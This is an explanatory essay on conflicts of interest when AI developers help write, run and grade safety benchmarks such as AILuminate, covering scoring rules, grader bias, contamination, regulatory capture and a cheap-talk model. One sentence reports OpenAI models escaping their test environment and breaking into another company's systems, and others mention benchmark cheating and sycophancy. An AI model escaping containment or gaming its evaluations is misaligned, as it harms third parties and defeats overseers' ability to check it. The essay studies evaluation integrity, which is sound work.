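# Conflicts of interest when AI developers help write the safety tests for their own models

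## Who writes, holds, runs and pays for an AI safety test

An AI safety test measures how often, or how easily, an AI system does something harmful, such as helping a user build a weapon or encouraging someone to hurt themselves. The companies that build AI systems often help write these tests. When the nonprofit consortium MLCommons launched AILuminate, a test that grades chatbots on how often they give dangerous answers, it named experts from Google, Meta and Microsoft among the people who had developed it. Models from all three companies then received grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, as did models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

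Engineers who help write the safety tests for their own models have a conflict of interest because private gain could sway their judgement about what a chatbot must refuse and how many bad answers are too many, whether or not it does. They owe that judgement to the people who will rely on the grade. How much the conflict matters depends on what the engineers control, since a test involves several jobs that different people can do.

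### The jobs in a test

Many AI safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Whoever writes a benchmark has to choose which harms it covers, write the questions and define an unacceptable answer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between controlling the framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and scorers to use) and contributing content to a framework that someone else has set. Work on the AILuminate benchmark was divided this way. A working group open to anyone chose the hazards by consensus, and three outside suppliers wrote the questions (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The suppliers therefore had little say over what the test treats as dangerous.

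Test custody is control over who can see a test's questions and answers, and when. It matters because of contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies, in the data that a developer uses to train or tune a model. A contaminated model can do well on the test without being any safer elsewhere. MLCommons gives developers a practice set and keeps back a hidden set of 12,000 questions for official grading. Hidden questions can still leak because an evaluator (the person or body that runs a test and reports the result) has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs there. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns that anyone who records them can easily put them in later training data by accident.

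Running a test takes computing power, access to the model and a choice of settings, which can change the grade. In the first AILuminate results, Mistral Large got "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output. Control of these resources also gives power over the test. In 2025 several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together, and Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They also examined twelve African evaluation projects. No team that designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it was rated more than partially independent. The sample is small, and the researchers made the ratings themselves from public documents, but the pattern is what one would expect if control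 of resources gives power over the test.

Grading 12,000 answers per model by hand is slow, so AILuminate uses several AI models together to judge them. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single grader might be biased towards systems from its own developer. The graders they considered included Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, so tested companies may have supplied some of the grading too. MLCommons keeps the final selection secret so that developers cannot tune their models against it.

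The grades yield a violation rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer that the test counts as unsafe:

violation rate = (unsafe answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

A model that gives 240 unsafe answers to 12,000 questions has a violation rate of 2%. Whether that is tolerable depends on the pass mark, the score that separates acceptable from unacceptable results, and setting it is a separate job. AILuminate has five grades, and all but the top one compare a model with a reference rate that comes from small, openly available models that score well on the test. "Good" means a rate between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference rate were 2%, a model could give almost 360 unsafe answers to the 12,000 questions and still be "Good". MLCommons describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety for a general chatbot, so the upper limit of that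 band is the closest thing AILuminate has to a pass mark.

The right to publish is a separate power, because an evaluator can find a problem and not be allowed to report it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leaving editorial control with evaluators, so that developers cannot suppress a finding merely because it is unflattering. Some secrecy is legitimate, however. According to a summary by the British government's UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate the test.

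Whoever pays for a safety test often chooses the evaluator too, but the two roles can be separated. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing who does them.

Four arrangements are common, and they usually divide the jobs like this:

| Job | Developer tests itself | Consortium publishes a benchmark | Developer hires an outside evaluator | Government institute tests |
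|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Developer | Working group, which may include developers | Evaluator, sometimes with the developer | Institute, sometimes with contractors |
| Holding the questions | Developer | Consortium staff | Evaluator | Institute |
| Running it | Developer | Consortium staff | Evaluator, with access from the developer | Institute, with access from the developer |
| Grading answers | Developer | Consortium's graders | Evaluator | Institute |
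| Setting the pass mark | Developer | Working group | Usually the developer | Developer, unless a law sets one |
| Publishing | Developer | Consortium | Evaluator, within agreed limits | Institute, often in part |
| Paying | Developer | Members and sponsors | Developer | Taxpayers |

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the developer's own column in a keynote: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (reported in Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Real cases often fit more than one column. The company Scale AI produced the chemistry benchmark DualChem, and experts from the US government advised on its scope and types of question (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Gray Swan, a security company, fits none of the four columns. Its researchers write the benchmarks, keep the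 questions private, test each new release and publish every result, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Even when a government institute runs the test, the developer keeps some influence, because the institute can't test a model before release unless the developer supplies it. For this reason, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under these agreements, the companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026).

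### Conflict of interest, bias, cheating and capture

People who object to developers writing tests can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A conflict of interest comes from a person's position. A judge who owns shares in a company has one as soon as a case about that company reaches her, even if she later rules against it. Bias is a fault in the test that makes it score some systems better or worse than their real behaviour warrants. Cheating is deliberately breaking the test's rules, for example by training a model on the hidden test set. Regulatory capture means steering rules towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's, which takes more than one slanted test question.

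A conflict of interest doesn't necessarily make a test worse. Suppose a Google engineer has seen her company's model fall for a certain trick, then joins a working group writing a safety test and argues for more questions that use the trick. She has a conflict of interest, but her involvement probably improves the test.

Bias can also arise when nobody stands to gain from it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions. Its organisers chose five models and kept only the questions that all five got wrong, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). This filter probably puts those five at a disadvantage in any comparison with a sixth model, whatever the organisers intended.

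A conflict of interest can bias a safety test without anyone breaking a rule. A company with influence over a benchmark can favour the areas where its models do well, leave out some kinds of failure, and retire questions once they become inconvenient, even though each question may be fair. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this is normal wherever the makers of a product also control or fund the instrument that measures it. "Normal" is a strong word for something that is hard to observe from outside, but the mechanism is real and does not require bad intent.

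In response to the worry about AI companies' employees working on its benchmark, MLCommons points to its directors' legal duties to the organisation, its open process and its use of several outside question writers. It concedes that any one test might favour one system over another, but sees little long-term incentive to cheat. It may well be right about the incentive, but that has little bearing on the bias that can enter when a group agrees on what to test. The outside writers only partly reduce this bias, because they work within hazards the group has already chosen.

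Conflicts of interest, bias, cheating and capture each require different evidence. A membership list is enough to establish a conflict of interest. Showing bias requires comparing the test's scores with another measure of how the same models behave. Proof of cheating has to come from training data or witnesses. Capture is the hardest to show, because it requires a judgment about what the rules would have been without the industry's influence.

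Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that an evaluator who depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to please them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, add that some evaluators have a conflict because they sell other services to the companies they test. Evaluators may also have political or ideological loyalties, which are harder to spot than a payment. Adan and colleagues therefore ask for more than financial independence. For them, an independent evaluator can form and publish a judgement without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers, and can also repeat the test and continue its work over time.

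### Why developers are in the room

Developers take part because they have things that a test needs, most obviously the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists access to the models and the developers' permission as requirements for outside risk assessment. Outside investigators who are let in may still be unable to use the model. In the summer of 2026 two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved.

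Developers also know how their models go wrong, because they see user data and the results of their own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. According to Dave and colleagues, regulators have to work from published scores, incident reports and press coverage. A group that wrote a test without knowing what developers know could easily fill it with questions about failures that developers have already fixed.

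Safety tests also need expert staff and money. To find out whether a model would help a biology novice make a pathogen, a test writer may need specialists to write the questions and people skilled at drawing out a model's full capabilities. Thurnherr and colleagues note that private companies hold much of this expertise and much of the data. They list high expertise and low cost as the advantages of letting AI companies develop tests, and the conflict of interest and weaker oversight as the disadvantages. AILuminate depended on volunteers to lead its eight workstreams and on sponsors, who could have their own models included in the first published results.

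Not all of these reasons justify giving a developer a seat in the group that decides what to test. A developer can lend a model or pay a fee without voting on the questions. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest ways to arrange the lending, including special research interfaces, work on the company's premises and a legal duty to share access. A developer's knowledge of failures is a stronger reason for a seat, because outsiders may not know what to ask for. Even then, the developer could give evidence and leave before the group decides. It would still choose what to disclose, but economists have worked out formal conditions under which relying on such an interested expert is worthwhile.

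### Why the results now matter

Laws, buyers and companies' own safety policies now refer to tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, and signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit to having qualified independent outsiders conduct evaluations. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

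Some of the detail behind such laws comes from consensus standards, which are technical documents that a committee of interested parties writes under rules that require general agreement and the handling of objections. Governments can adopt these standards into law instead of working out the technical detail themselves. Roberts and Ziosi explain in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that the standards European committees are writing for the EU's AI Act will create a presumption of conformity, meaning that a product that follows them counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. A company with people on the committee therefore helps decide what it will later have to prove.

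Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, also found that benchmarks and guidance from industry and engineering consortia such as MLCommons often work much like formal standards. Such a benchmark can gain the influence of a standard without going through a standards body's procedures.

Buyers are a second audience for safety test results. MLCommons (2026) announced a programme, whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that will reduce AILuminate results to a risk label for non-specialists. MLCommons wants companies to use the benchmark and the label when they assess suppliers. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems to these companies, so they could gain or lose sales because of the label.

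Developers' safety policies tie a model's release to capability thresholds that the developers set themselves, and include only loose commitments to outside evaluation. In their policies, Anthropic promises external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's safety claims and supplement its expertise.

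## How choices in a test's design change who passes

Suppose a working group tests two chatbots, A and B, on three hazards: weapons, fraud and self-harm. A gives unsafe answers to 1% of the weapons prompts, 1% of the fraud prompts and 10% of the self-harm prompts. B gives unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts on each hazard. These violation rates are all correct, but the group still has to decide how to use them to determine which chatbots pass.

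| Rule | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three hazards | 4% | 4% | Tie |
| Leave out self-harm | 1% | 4% | A looks safer |
| Count self-harm at half weight | 2.8% | 4% | A looks safer |
| Judge by the worst hazard | 10% | 4% | B looks safer |
| Allow at most 5% on average | Pass | Pass | Both pass |
| Allow at most 5% on the worst hazard | Fail | Pass | Only B passes |

A's maker can argue for leaving out self-harm without saying anything false, perhaps because those answers are hard to grade or another test covers them. B's maker can argue just as respectably for the worst-hazard rule, because a chatbot's good record on fraud doesn't help a user in crisis.

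The way hazard scores are combined can change which company comes out ahead. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, ran 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks and sorted the results under four hazards from the EU's code of practice. In one view of their dashboard, where higher scores mean safer models, xAI gets 59.6 overall and the Chinese company Z.ai gets 59.3. Leaving out manipulation widens xAI's lead to 65.6 against 63.0. If the companies are instead compared on their worst hazard, which is manipulation for both, Z.ai leads by 48.1 to 41.4.

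### Which hazards are in scope

A model can't fail a safety test because of a hazard the test leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known, predefined risks. Only 34% identify the risks they leave out.

AI companies can influence which harms a safety test covers without helping to write it. Five popular benchmarks that measure how models respond to harmful requests (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions) all take their hazards from AI companies' usage policies, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). A harmful use that no company prohibits is therefore unlikely to become a test question.

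A test's scope can also favour whoever has the most capable model. In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They combined each model's results on twelve ability tests, in subjects such as maths and medicine, into a single capability score. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse.

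Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The SAT and ACT maths exams, which American students take for university entry, correlate with each other at about the same level. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the correlation was −67%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The developer of a very capable model would therefore gain from a safety test full of questions like TruthfulQA's and lose from one that concentrated on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues called presenting gains in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing", and asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation.

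Whether a safety test appears to measure general capability depends partly on the scoring formula and partly on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores correlated strongly with scores on a general knowledge test (0.71) when the formula gave equal credit for catching unsafe records and clearing safe ones, but weakly (0.16) when it counted only clearing safe records. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models.

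Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may help weaker models.

### Which prompts, and how many

For each hazard, test designers must choose the setting and wording of the prompts. Emmerson and colleagues gave models requests as originally published, and again inside a simulated job with instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's safety score rose from 86 to 91 in the simulated job, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 72 to 52. DeepSeek would therefore do much better on a test of bare questions than on a test of agents at work. Some of the difference may come from the rewriting, since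 a human checker thought about one in eight sampled scenarios no longer tested the same harm.

The format of a question also affects safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, safety scores were about 5 points higher on a bias benchmark and about 20 points higher on a sycophancy benchmark. A program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI model graded the open ones, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of format and grading method.

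The number of prompts also affects whether a model passes. If each prompt is an independent trial, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 prompts without a failure. Its developer could then truthfully report that the test found none. Detecting rarer failures takes far more prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has about a 30% chance of showing no failures in 12,000, the size of AILuminate's hidden set.

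When a test sets a maximum violation rate, a small sample can especially help the worse product. Suppose the group applies the 5% limit to self-harm, where A's true violation rate is 10% and B's is 4%. With 100 prompts, A has about a 6% chance of passing. With 20 prompts, its chance rises to 39%, while B's is around 80% with either number. Saving money is a good reason to shorten the self-harm section, but doing so also greatly helps A. A margin of error beside each score would make the problem visible, but Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically report a single figure without one.

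### What counts as a violation

Most benchmarks sort answers into safe and unsafe and count the unsafe ones, so a tasteless joke and working instructions for a nerve agent can each add one to the total. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Even tests that only label responses safe or unsafe can define "unsafe" very differently. HarmEval counts a response as unsafe if it raises an ethical concern. JailbreakBench counts only responses with specific harmful details, and ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer that isn't a refusal. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran an experiment to measure how much these differences matter.

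One study split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer (the AI model that grades the answers, plus its instructions, scale and threshold). It then paired every set of prompts with every scorer, making 25 combinations. It tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three versions altered to stop them refusing requests, and six popular adaptations, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so differences between scorers can't come from changes in the models' behaviour.

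The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe. On the same prompts, StrongREJECT's scorer rated about 45% unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this comparison as suggestive because they had only 13 models.

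Changing the scorer moved models at the ends of the safety ranking less than those in the middle. The researchers left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of this comparison because it rated nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. One finance model ranged over nine places, and two other adapted models ranged over six. The choice of scorer is unlikely to make a very unsafe model look safe, but it can easily change which of two ordinary models ranks higher.

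The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud (a correlation of 0.84) but much less so for privacy (0.29). A developer who wanted to influence a test would thus have more room to do so in the privacy section, where there is less agreement to contradict. The experiment used fairly small open models and none of the leading commercial ones, so these effects may be larger or smaller in the products most people use.

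### Who or what grades the answers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the grading model and its instructions together. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the same grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and wrote twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The grader used each version to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Across the six models, most of the variation came from simple rewording.

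On these results, if the pass mark were 5%, MiniMax M2 would pass with all twelve versions, GPT-4.1 with eight, Kimi K2.5 with two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one, and DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 with none. No human graded the answers, so nobody knows which version is the most accurate. Zhang says the disagreement shows that the benchmark is under-specified, not that it is wrong.

People tend to worry that an AI grader will favour models from its own developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found some evidence of this in four families of open models. The same model's answers got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from a grader in their own family than from the other graders. But that experiment was about the general quality of answers, and the evidence from safety tests is weaker. A check for this favouritism in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found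 no strong pattern. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, three models share a family with one of the two graders. When the researchers used only the unrelated grader, none of the three moved more than two places in the ranking.

Telling a grader whose work it is judging may affect the score. In the experiments reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), graders' preference for their own work disappeared when they graded blind. Labelling a piece of work as the grader's own raised its score, whoever had produced it. This suggests that removing the labels is an easy precaution, though the experiments used sets of story constraints rather than safety answers.

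With two graders, the group must also decide how to score answers the graders disagree on. On one of KSAFE-MM's two question sets, 30.9% of answers counted as unsafe if either grader's objection was enough, and 13.8% if both had to object. The most and least vulnerable models stayed the same, so this choice would matter much more for a fixed pass mark than for a ranking of models.

### How the results combine, and where the pass mark sits

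Averages hide uneven performance within a hazard as well as between hazards. Emmerson and colleagues tried several versions of each question and gave two scores, an average over the versions and a worst-case score based on the model's worst result for each question. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B all averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 50, 49 and 36. A company whose model is usually safe but can easily be made to fail by rewording a question would naturally prefer the average.

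Weights are less visible than the choice between an average and a worst case, but they can matter as much. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each hazard by how common that kind of request is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95% of hateful requests and 85% of sexual ones, and sexual requests were about 42 times as common in a collection of real chats. That works out to roughly 130 times as many unsafe sexual answers as hateful ones. But if frequency were the only weight, requests for help with a biological weapon would have almost no effect on the score because they are so rare, so the test's designers would need to weigh severity as well. Each of these weights is open to argument, and each will suit some products better than others.

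Some summaries also factor in capability, on the theory that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built has a slider for how much capability counts, and moving it can substantially change the models' ranking. Companies with the most capable models therefore have an interest in leaving the slider at zero.

The group sets the pass mark last, when it may already have seen trial results. Two products with rates of 4% and 6% both pass with a limit of 7%, but only the first passes with a limit of 5%. A relative mark like AILuminate's also depends on which reference models the group picks. Gringras doubts that a single combined safety score should decide a release. On his mix of four benchmarks, such a score had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88, so it might be nearly useless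 or very reliable.

### When the test changes

A test that never changes favours developers who have had time to tune their models to it. Updating the test can also favour one company, for example if the new questions concentrate on a trick that company has already defended against. A test left unchanged can stop distinguishing between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider the ForbiddenQuestions scorer an example of a grader that no longer separates current models.

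Published safety benchmarks may often go without updates. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost and the lack of incentive, and one said he didn't know whether anybody was using his.

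The participants from industry said that their companies relied instead on internal evaluations, using attempts to provoke bad behaviour, user logs and user feedback. One participant thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety. These are the opinions of five people, found mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so they don't show how common either problem is.

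### What the results say about motives

The experiments above show how much design choices can favour a product, but not whether anyone has made those choices for that purpose. The researchers changed the settings themselves, mostly on benchmarks that other people had written, and did not look into why the original authors had chosen their prompts, scorers or limits. A test without self-harm questions is the same whether its writer left them out because the answers are hard to grade or because their chatbot does badly on them.

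A designer who makes seven choices, each with two defensible options, could produce 128 different tests, and a published benchmark is only one of them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that laws which require evaluation without saying what counts as valid evidence leave much of the discretion over these choices to developers. To show that a developer made a particular choice out of self-interest, an investigator would need to know who proposed it, what alternatives the group considered, and whether the proposer had already seen how their own model scored under each.

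## When it makes sense to let the tested party write the test

Outsiders can rarely find out why a developer preferred one test design to another, so a public body that wants a developer's help has to decide in advance how much to rely on that developer. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in older industries. Their theories of regulatory capture explain how companies can come to steer the rules that govern them, and a mathematical model shows when relying on a self-interested expert is still better than deciding without the expert's information.

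### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" because industries have more reason to pay attention than the public does. A favourable rule brings a few companies large gains and costs each member of the public so little that hardly anyone bothers to learn about it. Stigler put the cost of America's limits on oil imports at $5 billion or more a year, but a politician who opposed them would have angered the oil companies and won few votes.

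AI tests fit this pattern well. Suppose that dropping one section of a safety test would save five developers $10 million each and cost 100 million users the equivalent of 60 cents each in extra risk. The users would lose $60 million in total and the developers would gain $50 million, but only the developers would each have enough at stake to send someone to the meeting where the test is discussed.

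Stigler's theory also suggests who might resist tests that favor developers. He found that American states with a lot of livestock tended to license vets later, presumably because farmers had reason to oppose paying more. Banks and hospitals that buy chatbots could likewise resist, since a serious failure would do each of them great harm. Rival developers could also resist on some questions. In the earlier example, chatbot A's maker wants to leave self-harm out of the test, and chatbot B's maker has good reason to object. But both gain from a lenient pass mark, so competition between them would do little to keep it strict.

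The evidence for Stigler's theory is weaker than its fame suggests. He showed that in the 1930s states set tighter weight limits on lorries where railways made shorter hauls, which is where lorries competed with them most. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese relay an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that long hauls are also a sign of a sparse population, and heavy lorries endanger fewer people there. The limits may have served the railways, the public or both. Industries also tend to have an advantage but sometimes lose. Carrigan and Coglianese note that within a few years of Stigler's article, the US government deregulated airlines and trucking and passed environmental rules that industry opposed.

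Stigler expected companies to seek rules that keep new rivals out. In AI the bigger worry seems to be weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. A former congressional staffer described a case in between, where large companies get their existing practices written into law, pay nothing extra, and force everyone else to match them. The equivalent in testing would be a benchmark that covers exactly what the largest developers already check.

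### Knowledge as a source of influence

Stigler treated regulation as a product that goes to whoever can offer the most for it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole rejected this account in one version of their paper on capture and traced an industry's power to what it knows. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they found that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. If a regulator could easily check a company's claims, the company would gain little from winning the regulator over.

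By this reasoning, a developer has the most influence over a test before it releases the model, when nobody else has used that model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly lists fast innovation, the information gap and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely in AI generally.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a government responds to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake in regulation. A test could do this by avoiding a single pass/fail line, which makes every point near it worth arguing over. But if little depends on the score, developers have less reason to improve it.

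Companies can also gain influence by supplying too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how American agencies must consider everything anyone submits about a proposed rule, though senders don't have to be brief. As letters, studies, meetings and appeals accumulate, groups with little money can't keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from those who remain. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anybody.

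This could happen in a working group that writes AI tests. A developer can assign five engineers to read every draft question and trial result, while a children's charity might have one person free for one afternoon a week. After a few months, the charity might stop coming even though nobody forced it out.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Companies supplied less evidence than most other groups. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations, which often speak for industry, 1.7 times as many. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

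That result counts against a simple version of Wagner's theory, but it is weaker evidence about test writing. Citation counts don't measure how much work a comment makes for its readers. Anyone can also read a public comment, while a working group may settle a question in a call that leaves no record. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, withholding information came up in nine interviews and flooding officials with it in one. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the... technical weeds", where they know all the numbers and the other side doesn't.

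### A shared outlook

The legal scholar James Kwak proposed in 2013 that regulators can come to favour an industry without payment or pressure, because they see its people as members of their own group, move in the same circles, or defer to their status. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture. Their interviewees worried most about status, which came up in seven interviews. One said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that people who really understand AI aren't afraid of it. No interviewee thought AI regulators identified with the industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

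A shared outlook could affect a test through assumptions that nobody thinks to question, for example that a harm matters only if a program can score it. Safeguards based on people's employers would also miss it. A balance rule, which limits the share of seats or votes held by one kind of interest, counts a professor as an academic even if her laboratory relies on a developer's computers. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of critics of corporate influence, at a conference on AI ethics, how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. The anecdote shows how closely connected the field is, but not that anyone's judgement has shifted. Kwak's theory of capture is probably the hardest to test.

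### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter, who edited a 2013 collection on preventing capture with the historian David Moss, argues that a rule that matches one group's wishes isn't enough to show capture. Wei and colleagues draw on his work for their definition, which requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it.

To show that developers captured a safety test, an accuser would therefore have to describe the test that would have served the public, show that the real one falls short of it in the developers' favour, and show that something the developers did caused the shortfall. If a working group cuts its self-harm section because grading is expensive, and A's maker never raised the subject, A's maker was lucky but didn't capture the group. Describing the test that would have served the public may be the hardest part. When Wei and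 colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

In early 2024, most of the interviewees didn't think that US AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Later work has a more alarmed tone. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were stories about regulation stifling innovation and attempts to get around existing law. The count can't show that the problem has worsened since 2024, because the two studies measured different things. It also records tactics, while Carpenter's standard would require evidence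 that a tactic changed a rule.

If developers were excluded, the remaining test writers wouldn't necessarily be neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the interests of many other established groups, including lawyers, media companies and universities. If only lawyers wrote a test of an AI model's legal advice, they might make it too strict for reasons that have little to do with safety.

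### A model of relying on an interested expert

Even if a developer is sure to push for an easier test, a public body may do better with its help than without it. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information a self-interested expert's advice can convey. Twenty years later Wouter Dessein compared taking such advice with letting the expert decide.

Suppose a government institute has to choose how strict a test should be. The right strictness is somewhere between 0 and 1, and as far as the institute knows every value is equally likely. The developer knows the right value but wants the test to be laxer by a fixed amount, b. The institute's loss is the square of the gap between the strictness chosen and the right one, so missing by twice as much is four times as bad. (Zero is the lowest value that could be right. A test can be laxer still, so a developer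 with a free hand may go below it.)

If the institute decides without any help, its best choice is 0.5. On average, the squared miss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the institute lets the developer decide, the test always comes out too lax by b, and the loss is b². When b = 0.05, the loss is 0.0025, about a thirtieth of the loss from deciding blind. When b = 0.3, it is 0.09, slightly more than the loss from deciding blind. The two losses are equal when b is about 0.29.

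The institute could also ask the developer for advice and make the decision itself. It can't take an exact number at face value, because the developer would understate it by 0.05. If the institute added 0.05 to correct for this, the developer would understate it by more. The developer can therefore credibly report only a rough category. With b = 0.05, it can say that the right strictness is low (below 0.53), medium (0.53 to 0.87) or high (above 0.87), and the institute then picks the middle of that category, about 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93.

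The developer has no reason to lie about the category. If the right value is 0.53, the developer wants 0.48, which is halfway between the 0.27 that follows a report of "low" and the 0.70 that follows "medium", so it is indifferent between the two reports. If the right value is lower, it prefers "low", and if it is higher, "medium". For this to hold at every boundary, each category has to be narrower than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. A fourth category would need a negative width, so advice can convey at most three. The average loss is about 0.016, six times as large as when the developer decides. With b = 0.3, each category would have to be narrower than the last by 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so the advice conveys nothing.

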